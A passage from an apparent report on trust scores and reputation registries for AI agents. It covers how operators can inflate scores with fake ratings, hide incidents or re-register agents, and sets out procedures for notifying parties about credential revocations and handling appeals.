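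ERC-8004, the blockchain standard for agents, has a reputation registry where anyone can post feedback about an agent and each reader decides how to interpret it. Shen and colleagues counted 505,567 entries by September 2026, from only 21,872 addresses. On one blockchain, 108 addresses had written 29,626 entries, and on another, a single address had written every entry.

### What a score hides, and who can manipulate it

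A single trust score doesn't show why an agent received it. Hood's sample agent scores 0.78 overall, with 0.95 for identity, 0.80 for attestation, 0.70 for past behaviour and 0.85 for compliance. Another agent could score 0.78 with a spotless record and a poorly established identity. A verifier also can't reproduce the sample agent's total without the issuer's formula, because the four scores average 0.825.

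Hood answers that issuers should publish the separate scores and the method, and let a very low score for identity or attestation dominate the total. This helps, but publication is optional, and the draft leaves the calculation of the scores for past behaviour and compliance to a later version. Even with a separate behaviour score of 0.70, the payment company couldn't tell whether the agent had skipped order checks or emailed strangers. A record of "three early payments in 4,000 refunds" would be more useful to the company than either the total or the behaviour score.

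Feedback can also be fake. If 20 real customers rate an agent 0.6 on average and its operator buys 80 ratings of 1.0, the average rises to 0.92. Shen and colleagues conclude that the registries prove only that a record exists. They suggest making feedback harder to fake, for example by requiring a deposit or proof that each reviewer is a distinct person.

A deposit deters cheating only if the expected loss exceeds the gain. If fake ratings bring in $500 and there is a 25% chance of losing the deposit, the deposit must exceed $500/0.25, or $2,000. Someone also has to decide whether a rating is fake. The payment company can avoid much of this problem by counting only feedback that comes from businesses it knows and is backed by transaction records.

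An operator can also hide incidents, and a score that falls after every report encourages this. Hood recommends relying on observable evidence instead of operators' self-reports. For refunds, that evidence can come from the payment company's ledger. An issuer could also reduce the penalty for incidents that the operator reports promptly and increase it for those that someone else discovers.

An operator can also escape a bad record by starting again with a new name. Under Hood's draft, new agents should score between 0.40 and 0.60, so an operator whose agent had fallen to 0.30 would gain by registering a replacement. Linking the record to the company's legal identity would make this harder.

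A verifier can reasonably use a score to decide which agents to examine or which limits to lower, but the score shouldn't override a failed check. For example, a score of 0.95 doesn't justify a payment if the agent's credential has been revoked.

### Notice and appeal

Each party needs to hear only about the alarms that concern it. The specification's owner should know about any confirmed drift, because she decides whether the new behaviour is acceptable. The testing firm needs to know when the agent's behaviour no longer matches the test results in its credential. The payment company should hear when drift affects its risk, for example when the agent goes from refunding 40% of requests to refunding 60%. Customers should hear when a fault has affected their money or data.

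The testing firm may not know whom to warn, because a private status list hides which companies rely on a credential. The retailer knows where its agent presented the credential but has a commercial reason to stay silent. The payment company can use its contract to require notice within a day of any completed violation or agreed level of drift. It can also subscribe to all of the testing firm's revocations without revealing anything to the firm about individual agents.

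A useful notice includes the details of the revocation. *OpenAgenet* (2026), a proposed architecture for networks of agents, requires an authorised party to make each status change and record the credential, its subject, the old and new status, the reason and the time. The testing firm should add the date from which the credential was unreliable. If the firm finds that it misgraded the original tests, the payment company may need to review every refund since 1 December, not just those made after the revocation.

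Appeal procedures are much less developed. Hood mentions that credit bureaus already offer dispute resolution, but the draft defines no procedure for agents. It also postpones the question of how to revoke a verified agent's status when its operator loses control of its domain.

The retailer should be able to contest a revocation, because the testing firm can make mistakes and a competitor could send the firm false reports. When someone may have stolen a key, the firm has to act before hearing the retailer's side. It can suspend the credential at once, send the retailer the evidence and have a person who wasn't involved in the decision review the reply within, say, two days. The payment company should be able to submit evidence too, since it may have records that the other two don't. Customers need a separate way to challenge refunds that the agent denied while it was faulty.

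*OpenAgenet* distinguishes restoring a suspended credential from issuing a new one. If the retailer shows that the alarm was false and the agent hasn't changed, the firm can restore the old credential. If the retailer repaired the agent, the old credential describes the faulty version, and the firm should test the repaired agent before it issues a new credential. In either case, the firm should send the outcome to everyone who received the original notice, or some verifiers may keep refusing the cleared agent.
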